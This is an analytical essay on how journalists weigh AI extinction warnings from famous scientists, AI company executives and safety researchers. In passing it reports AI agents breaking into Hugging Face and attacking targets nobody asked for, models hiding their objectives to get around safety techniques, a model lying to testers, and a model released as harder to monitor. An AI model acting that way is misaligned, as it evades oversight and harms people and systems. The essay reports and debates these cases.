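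How much an inventor understands also depends on the invention. An engineer who designs a bridge chooses every beam, but a researcher who trains a neural network chooses the learning procedure and the data, and the procedure sets the connection strengths. So a person can know how networks learn without knowing what a particular network has learned. Even after half a century of work on neural networks, Hinton had to try ChatGPT to find out whether it could explain a pun he had made about Fox News, and he was astonished when it did.

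People inside the companies can try the newest systems first. Bengio in effect told reporters to call sources other than himself when he commented on Coxon's resignation. He said that scientists at the leading companies often notice risks months before a model's release, and that the public needs to hear from them.

Alignment is also its own research subject. Knowing how networks learn surely helps, but it doesn't answer the main questions. Hinton has suggested that AI must have something like maternal instincts. When a senator in Ottawa asked him about this and how a government might bring it about, he replied, "We don't even know if it is possible."

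Forecasting is a different kind of expertise, and Hinton has a record in it. In 2016 he made a well-known prediction that radiologists would lose their work to AI, which he told the Canadian senators "didn't come to pass". Hospitals adopted AI for reading scans, but they then had many more scans interpreted, and radiologists now work alongside the software. Hinton was broadly right about the technology but wrong about what people would do with it. He also failed to foresee how quickly neural networks would improve. Rothman writes that for decades Hinton thought of them as a project that might succeed a century later, after his death.

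It would be unfair to make too much of one bad forecast, since Hinton also staked his career on neural networks when most researchers thought them mildly interesting at best, and was right. But a forecast of extinction depends even more on matters outside computer science than the forecast about radiologists did, including how governments will react, how hard it is to make a deadly virus, and whether competing companies would stop in time. Some people work on forecasting directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI was partly forecasting, told a US Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of companies automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gives the text). He may be wrong too, but everyone will be able to see by 2029 whether it happened.

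Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that some of what Coxon said was within his expertise and some was not, and that the media too rarely distinguish the two. Coxon knew what his colleagues believed, but that doesn't establish that they were right. The same distinction applies to Hinton, and to Marcus himself when he faults the warners in the same post for not understanding how war works.

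Hinton sometimes declines to answer questions outside his expertise. When a Canadian senator asked him how to protect data that American companies store in Canada, he said he was no expert on cybersecurity or privacy and couldn't say anything sensible. But at the same hearing he guessed at the real purpose of the US Department of Government Efficiency and at why California's governor had vetoed an AI bill. People ask famous scientists about all sorts of subjects, and it would take unusual discipline to decline every time.

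The simplest objection to relying on the trio's fame is probably that they disagree with each other. Hinton and LeCun won the same prize for the same body of work. If that work enabled a person to tell whether AI threatens humanity, they should have reached similar answers, and they haven't. So a reporter can't use the Turing Award to decide between them. The two-to-one split doesn't settle the question either, because three people are too few to show much about what AI researchers in general believe.

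### Two replies on their behalf

A defender could answer that Hinton and Bengio no longer rely on their old work, because they have since studied the danger itself. This is a good reply for Bengio, who runs an institute devoted to the problem. His suspicion that training rewards undetected cheating is also a specific claim that other researchers can test. The reply is weaker for Hinton, who told his university in 2023 that he was "just sounding the alarm". Still, readers can weigh his argument about subgoals on its merits, which would be the same if an unknown graduate student had made it.

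The other reply is that both men are warning against their own life's work. People seldom damage their own reputations without meaning what they say, which is why courts give some weight to statements against interest. Hinton was also an optimist when the Telegraph profiled him, so he has changed his mind since. This is decent evidence that he is sincere.

Sincere people can be mistaken, though, and Hinton may have sacrificed less by giving the warnings than the argument implies. He won the Nobel Prize about seventeen months after he started giving them. A scientist who says his field might end human history is also saying it is about the most important field there is. LeCun has more commercial interest in dismissing the risk than Hinton has in warning about it, but that is no reason to think LeCun is wrong.

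On balance, their fame is a good reason to listen when they explain what neural networks can do or why machines smarter than people are plausible, but a much weaker reason to adopt their view of how likely extinction is.

### What readers lose

Readers don't always get the three men's views accurately, either. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent probability was not unreasonable and that nobody knew how to estimate it. The News International and Wallstreetcn's summary both reported that he had endorsed a probability of "over" 10 per cent, and gave the accurate version only further down the page. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026), in an insurance trade magazine, did better by saying in its summary that experts are guessing at the odds.

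Extinction stories also tend to leave out Hinton's other worries. In Ottawa he began with AI-driven echo chambers, mass surveillance and online fraud, and described the existential threat as longer-term. Asked what kept him up at night, he talked about engineered viruses, corrupted elections and unemployment. He wanted governments to deal with these problems urgently, but a headline about the godfather and the end of humanity leaves all of this out.

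The bigger problem is that other experts get left out. Hinton guessed in Ottawa that perhaps 1 per cent of AI researchers, or fewer, work on the existential threat. If he is roughly right, a reporter who looks among the most famous names in AI will mostly miss them. When they do appear in the news, they often have vaguer titles. The headline of *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) identifies David Krueger only as a "researcher". He is an AI researcher in Montreal who thinks that merely slowing AI development will not prevent extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, but its headline credits "pioneers".

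The senators' briefing in September had a better mix of experts than many stories do. Curi (2026) broke the news for Axios in *Scoop*, and Stan (2026) listed the speakers in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*: Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. No one from the large AI companies was due to speak. Common Dreams introduced Hinton by his Nobel Prize and his nickname, and Cotra by her investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Readers could tell from Cotra's introduction why she was a better person than Hinton to ask how the agents had escaped.

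## How much weight should AI executives' warnings about their own products carry?

No one from the large AI companies spoke at the senators' briefing in September, but reporters often quote these companies' executives as authorities on the dangers of their own products, especially Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. These men know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. They also have far more money at stake than most sources, so readers have reason to wonder why they are issuing warnings.

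### Executives as authorities

On 26 January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and cleverly. Axios introduced him as the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business, a description that could also serve as advertising. The warning came from a 38-page essay that Axios had received before publication. A day later, Kahn (2026) told Fortune's readers in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that the essay was a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

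Weinberg points out in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem* that Amodei habitually publishes his most important messages as essays on his own website. Like press releases, these essays give reporters long, quotable passages at once but no chance to ask questions.

In September, AFP based a whole headline on three executives' views: *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Altman and Musk are Amodei's rivals, but they run the same kind of business and were reacting to his essay, so their agreement corroborates his view less than readers might assume.

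Nielsen reviewed research on AI news and concluded that journalists often take industry claims about what AI can do, or might do later, at face value. Nielsen was mostly describing optimistic coverage, but the problem applies to warnings too. An executive who says his product might escape human control is also saying that it is extremely powerful, so a reporter who prints the warning without checking it also repeats the claim about the product's power.

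### The slowdown calls of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic declined to pause development on its own. The company argued that if a single lab stopped, the field's leader might change but the wider deliberation needed would not follow (Quartz, 2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

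By 12 September Amodei had decided that pacing frontier AI development was necessary, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

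He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal, but the other two depended on other companies and governments. He also wrote that "pacing" did not mean halting, and that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

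The other executives were divided. Huamani (2026) collected their responses for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was correct. He had already proposed an industry standards body, which he said the industry would probably have to fund. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

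Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that every company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. A reporter who mentions Anthropic's finances when quoting Amodei's warning should also mention Nvidia's when quoting Huang's reassurance.

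### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they argue the executives' public replies to Amodei amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination began with the July statement. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Fortune put this point at the top of its version of the story, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026).

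Amodei had anticipated in his essay that antitrust law might stand in the way, and he asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety. The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements, so a reporter could have found the extinction claim on both sides of the case.

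The suit raises a possible motive that critics of AI marketing tend to overlook. AI companies spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and they might all save money if they slowed down together. But executives who sincerely feared a catastrophe would also have posted their agreement with Amodei, so the posts don't establish that saving money was the motive.

### What Anthropic told investors

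Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October. A prospectus has to list the risks of buying the stock. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. The company also warned that misaligned systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The prospectus was fairly similar to a spoof that Semafor had published in September in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), which declined to guarantee the survival of civilisation.

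Some of the less dramatic passages are more informative. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and the company said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. A reporter can ask an outside specialist about the evidence for the first two claims.

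Much of the coverage focused on the length of the risk section. ABC News put the page count in its headline, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) compared the risk sections of several technology companies' filings and found that Anthropic's had 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600. But the section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people consider a threat to humanity, had 50,400. Anthropic's section also covers its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation, so the word count is a poor measure of how worried the company is about extinction.

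Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and takes extinction risk seriously, got nearly the opposite impression of Anthropic's IPO filing from the one in the headlines. In his reading, set out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else, and suggested that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus for the public.

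### Why warn people about your own product?

People usually explain such warnings by saying that the executive believes them, is advertising how powerful the product is, wants rules that burden rivals, or is protecting the company from lawsuits. An executive can easily have several of these motives at once.

The best evidence that the executives are sincere is probably what they said before they had chatbots to sell. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in October 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he and Musk helped launch OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed.

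Some of the executives' critics accept that these warnings can be sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but does not say the same of Altman or Musk. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, believes that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers who made headlines in September, spoke in good faith.

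But someone can hold a belief sincerely and not act on it much. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". But a few weeks later, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that recursive self-improvement was the core of its business plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also indicated that it would not slow down alone. Its defence, as in June, is that stopping alone would hand the lead to somebody else. This may well be right, but an executive who didn't believe his own warnings would say the same thing, so the defence doesn't help readers judge whether he is sincere.

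The most popular alternative view is that the warnings are a sales pitch. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that companies raising this much money need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end history. He jokes that a system capable of ending civilisation should be able to answer a customer's emails. He also notes that this year's warnings came as both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public.

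If the warnings are advertising, though, they are an odd kind. In August the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied that the public's hostility came mainly from a lack of trust, and that AI companies had yet to deliver on their big promises. Serazio's own research also counts somewhat against him. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and those he describes offer help with book clubs, fan letters and eulogies. AI companies apparently prefer to be reassuring when they pay for advertising. A defender of the criticism could say that the warnings are meant for investors, who may be impressed by the same thing that alarms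 voters.

Serazio says that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. That version of the criticism is probably correct, but it doesn't show whether the speakers believe their warnings.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, prefers the third explanation. 404 Media quoted his accusation that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry, or one company in it, gets the rules written for its own benefit. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made a similar accusation when Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* explained how this might work: Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with complicated rules, and a ten-person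 start-up can't.

Anthropic tries to influence legislation. In June 2026 Amodei announced that the company was releasing its own legislative proposal on testing the most capable models, and promised "substantial financial backing" for its policy work. Anthropic often supports rules it already follows, so complying with them would cost it less than it would cost other companies.

However, those rules don't fit the start-up argument very well. In a post on X in August, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million, which would include the ten-person start-up. He also said that slowing the very best models would hurt the leading companies and help those catching up. But exemptions for small companies don't settle the matter, because Anthropic's most serious rivals are OpenAI and Google. Karpf accuses Anthropic of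 seeking an advantage over these competitors by asking the government to impose Anthropic's testing practices on the whole industry. He agrees with Sacks about the motive but wants the opposite response, because he thinks the government should regulate AI companies much more aggressively.

Fear of lawsuits helps explain the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, but not those in Amodei's essays, which helped to bring about a lawsuit. Investors can sue a company that concealed an important risk, so its lawyers have every reason to include anything that might conceivably go wrong. Before the filing, The State of AI, a small news site, argued that talking about extinction had long carried little risk for Anthropic and had helped to set it apart from competitors, whereas a prospectus is signed by the company's officers and directors. That makes a false reassurance in the document legally risky but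 does much less to discourage an exaggerated warning, so a reporter shouldn't present the filing as a confession.

### How far a warning should move a reader

Some arithmetic helps show how much the other motives matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.3 probability that an executive believes the danger is serious. Suppose also that an executive who believes this would warn the public with probability 0.6, since some worried executives keep quiet. Finally, suppose the other motives are strong enough that an executive who doesn't believe it would still warn with probability 0.4.

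Suppose that 30 of 100 AI executives believe in the danger, and 18 of them warn about it. Of the 70 who don't believe in it, 28 warn about it anyway. Then 18 of the 46 warnings are sincere, so after hearing one, the reader should raise the probability that the executive believes it only slightly, from 30 to 39 per cent.

Suppose instead that warning would hurt executives who don't believe in the danger, so they would do it only with probability 0.1. Then just 7 of the 70 warn, 18 of the 25 warnings are sincere, and the probability that a given warning is sincere rises to 0.72. The executive may have used the same words in both cases, but in this one he would have been less likely to say them without meaning them.

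If executives who believe a warning and executives who don't are equally likely to give it, the warning is no evidence of sincerity. The risk section of a prospectus probably comes close to this, because the lawyers would want it included whatever the executives believed. Repeated warnings add little evidence, since whatever led an unbelieving executive to give one warning would lead him to give ten.

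Expensive actions are more informative. Suppose the executive in the first case, who had a 0.39 probability of being sincere, then gives up a large contract for safety reasons. If a sincere executive would do this with probability 0.3 and an insincere one with probability 0.05, the probability that he is sincere rises to 0.79. These numbers are all invented and readers will disagree about them, but they can at least see which number they disagree about.

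The calculation measures only sincerity, so a reader who was certain that Amodei believes every word would still not know whether he is right. Worried people may also be more likely to join a company like his. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of its reputation for responsible practices. Its workforce would therefore probably be full of people who fear AI whether or not the fear is justified.

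Executives who dismiss the risk deserve the same skepticism. A chip maker who was privately worried might still tell reporters that no new laws were needed, so Huang's reassurance is also weak evidence of what he thinks, and even weaker evidence that AI is safe.

### What a reporter can add

Reporters can judge an executive's warnings partly by evidence that the executive's public relations staff didn't supply. Internal documents are often the most useful. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. The next month Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, in which the company argued that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The two positions are compatible, since a person could want strict rules for future models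 and light ones for GPT-3. But readers who knew only about the testimony would have known only part of what OpenAI wanted.

Reporters can also compare what executives say with what their companies do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. The pause must have been expensive, but a company that had just embarrassed itself might have done it anyway. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon blanket permission for any lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that it could lose customers over the dispute.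 This is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept losses on principle, but it is weaker evidence of how it would act on the risk of extinction, because the dispute was about surveillance and weapons.

Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times. A reporter could ask him for a list, with dates and amounts, and then ask competitors and former employees whether it is accurate.

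An outside evaluator can examine the danger itself, which documents and conduct can't settle. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In his September essay Amodei had suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He doubts that evaluators who have desks at Anthropic but earn much less than its staff would stay independent for long, since many would end up applying for jobs there. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. So a reporter who quotes an evaluator should find out who pays for the work, whether the company can end the evaluator's access, and whether the evaluator can publish without permission.

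Reporters can also ask better follow-up questions. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had, and complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at his estimate of more than 10 per cent. Amodei's claim about the botnet is specific enough to investigate. A reporter could ask him what his estimate of 6 to 12 months is based on, then ask a security researcher who owns no AI shares whether it is plausible.

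## Why are working safety researchers rarely quoted?

A reporter who wants to check a claim like Amodei's about the botnet could call a working safety researcher. These researchers seem to appear in extinction stories much less often than executives or the three godfathers, but this is only an impression because nobody has counted them. Existing counts of sources in AI news put a safety researcher at OpenAI under industry and one at a university under academia, so readers can't separate safety researchers from their colleagues.

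Whether safety researchers are rarely quoted also depends on the comparison. If they made up 3 per cent of the sources in stories about AI extinction risk, that would be more than Hinton's guess at their share of the field, but still strangely low for stories about the subject they study.

### Permission to speak

Many safety researchers work for the companies whose products they study, and those companies control much of what they say in public. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish and post online around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about appearances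 rather than the quality of the work. He said this review influenced which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may not release.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave Fortune (2024) a similar account, describing a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can). Both men had left the company, and staff who had no trouble with the review have less reason to tell a reporter about it.

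These restrictions affect the news even when no reporter has asked for an interview, because reporters often find researchers through their papers. An interview is probably harder to get approved than a paper, since the company has less control over what gets printed. The company can also discourage candour without firing anyone, by refusing permission for the next interview. Researchers who want to keep giving interviews therefore have a reason to speak carefully, which makes them less quotable.

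### Contracts, dismissals and the law

Contracts can restrict researchers even after they leave a company. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to reveal its secrets, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise it. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) put the shares he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that Kokotajlo had joined hoping the company would invest more in safety research as its systems improved, and left because in his view it didn't.

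In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), while the well-known scientists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter by name.

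Google DeepMind had a similar dispute in 2026. Two of its researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, which led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The contracts contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises Washington Post reporting that dozens of employees joined a group to discuss the clause and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. It has begun removing it from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One employee concluded that if the company can't enforce the clause, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

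The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* confuses non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which protect secrets, with non-disparagement clauses, which restrict criticism. Without the non-disparagement clause, DeepMind's researchers could say Google is careless, but they presumably still couldn't describe an unreleased model to a reporter.

Researchers can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details of the alleged breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires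 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), gives more of the researchers' side. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and outsiders can't really tell who is right. But a researcher still at OpenAI who reads that a colleague may have lost his job for talking to an evaluator the company itself had hired will probably hesitate to ring a newspaper.

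The law offers such a researcher little protection. Most whistleblower laws cover people who report a violation of the law, and building a dangerous AI system may not be illegal. California's SB 53 does cover warnings about AI safety, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify.

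Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would protect AI employees who disclose any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to go further, use the example of an employee who warns a government body to show the gap in current law. It is less clear how much Grassley's bill would help someone who gave the same warning to a newspaper.

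### Should researchers talk to journalists?

Some safety researchers are free to speak to journalists but choose not to. Many of them read and write on LessWrong, an internet forum. An AI reporter who reviewed earlier posts there for a guide called *How to Talk to Journalists* found that they often seemed to advise against doing so. The reporter's example was Nathan Young's *Advice for journalists*, in which Young says he treats journalists like "a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers".

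Part of this distrust goes back to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter whose article about the blog Slate Star Codex angered many forum members. LessWrong's *Journalism* page lists two posts in which the same member interviewed Metz about his reporting.

Researchers reasonably fear being misquoted. The AI reporter admits in *Read more news* that journalists mostly don't write for experts, so they give up some nuance. For a safety researcher, that nuance may be the whole finding. If a model lied to its testers only after they told it to pursue a goal no matter what, a story that leaves out the instruction is misleading even if every quoted word is accurate. One person replying to Young thought a source would be fine with a journalist acting in good faith but could do nothing about one acting in bad faith. Another said that journalists who can't get one expert will usually look for a different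 one.

The reporter argues the opposite in *Why Talk to Journalists*. Misquotation is rarer than people on the forum think, and researchers can reduce the risk by choosing experienced reporters who know the subject. Even an article that misquotes a researcher may be better than it would have been without the interview. If safety researchers refuse to talk, reporters will rely on less scrupulous sources, often the companies' own public relations staff.

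The post also argues that one quotation can change a story. When CNN reported on a suicide involving ChatGPT, an anonymous former OpenAI employee told the reporter that "the race is incredibly intense" and that companies were rushing. The quotation connected a single death to the wider question of safety. The post also says that employees who think they might one day blow the whistle should practice talking to journalists beforehand.

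The reporter has an interest in getting sources to talk, and gives no figures on how often reporters misquote them. The CNN example should also make readers a little wary, since a person who can steer a story towards safety could steer it elsewhere. But the argument about who replaces a silent researcher is strong, and Asmussen made the same point about vaccines.

*How to Talk to Journalists* also explains the terms on which a source can speak:

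- On the record, which is the default, the reporter can print what the source says with the source's name.
- On background, the reporter can use it but gives a description such as "a researcher at the company" instead of a name.
- Off the record, the reporter can't use it directly but can try to get the same information from somebody else.

People use these terms loosely, so the guide recommends that sources ask how the reporter will identify them and whether the reporter will quote or paraphrase them. The source needs the reporter's agreement before saying anything sensitive. The agreement covers only what the reporter publishes, so a source who wants the conversation itself kept secret has to ask for that too. No law enforces these agreements, but reporters who break them damage their own reputations. The guide also suggests preparing one to three main points, with simple analogies.

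Speaking on background suits a nervous employee, but it makes the quotation less useful. A precise description of the source is more convincing to readers, but it also helps the employer work out who talked. If a company has a dozen people on its safety team, "a member of the safety team" may be nearly as revealing as a name.

### Why reporters don't call them

Newsrooms have few reporters who know which safety researchers to call. *The case for journalism on AI*, which a new employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism wrote in early 2025, cites a colleague's estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. The estimate was informal, and newsrooms were already trying to expand their AI coverage, so the numbers are probably higher now. Specialist reporters are more likely to read trade and scientific journals and to know other experts,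 according to *What motivates the press*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. A general reporter has little time to learn the subject, and has heard of Hinton but probably not of Korbak.

In other sciences, journals help reporters find researchers they don't know. EarthScope's *Interacting with media*, a guide for scientists, explains that some prominent journals let reporters see papers a few days early if they agree not to publish their stories before a set time. Reporters use those days to call an author, whose contact details the journal may provide, and other researchers who can comment on the work.

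Safety researchers often bypass journals and conferences because they find them too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Researchers at other organizations often post a paper on LessWrong or another website as soon as they finish it. Reporters may then get no advance copy and have no time to find an outside opinion while the paper is still news.

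Safety results are also harder to fit into a short quotation than a warning like Hinton's "we're toast." To describe an experiment fairly, a researcher has to explain what the testers asked the model to do, what it could see and how often it misbehaved.

Some editors may also wonder whether the field is sound, as plenty of academics have. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of alignment researchers as of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The field is young and concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many researchers work, live and socialise together. One group of scientists compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They warned that most of the papers come from a small,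 overlapping set of authors who are already convinced that extremely powerful AI is near and may read too much into what the models do.

An author's possible bias is a good reason for a reporter to get a second opinion from someone outside the author's circle, which takes more work in a field where so many people know each other. It doesn't justify replacing the author with a famous scientist or a chief executive, since they have their own biases and usually haven't run the experiments.

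### Resignations bring names

Safety researchers and evaluators appear to have become more visible since 2025, though nobody has counted. The Associated Press mentioned METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in in its coverage of the OpenAI firings, and Transformer quoted Hobbhahn and several other working researchers by name.

More company staff also speak under their own names. In 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them comment on Musk's lawsuit against the company. Less than two weeks later several of them, including Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Jacob Hilton, signed an open letter that also criticised OpenAI, Fortune reported. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with his warning but did not leave. Such announcements were common enough by then that the headline of KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* referred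 to "another" AI employee quitting. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes sending Demis Hassabis a proposal about the company's military work, and says senior policy staff neglected the proposal until Google signed a deal with the Pentagon.

Hubinger is something of an exception, because most of these people made news by leaving or losing their jobs. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the pattern in 2024. A company gives a safety team priority for a while, then loses interest and cuts its funding, and some of the staff go to a reporter or publish an open letter. By then the researcher is a party to a dispute as well as an expert, and reporters naturally ask about the dispute. Readers of the Associated Press story about the firings learned why Korbak thought he had lost his job and that METR had published a detailed report, but not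 what METR had found.

People who quit are also a biased sample of safety researchers. Those who think their employer is handling the danger reasonably well tend to stay, and staying rarely makes the news.

### What a researcher could have explained

Balesni had been working with several companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning comprehensible to humans. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can have a second AI system check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor, according to Koch and his co-authors. A reader who saw both statements would have little idea what OpenAI was worried about.

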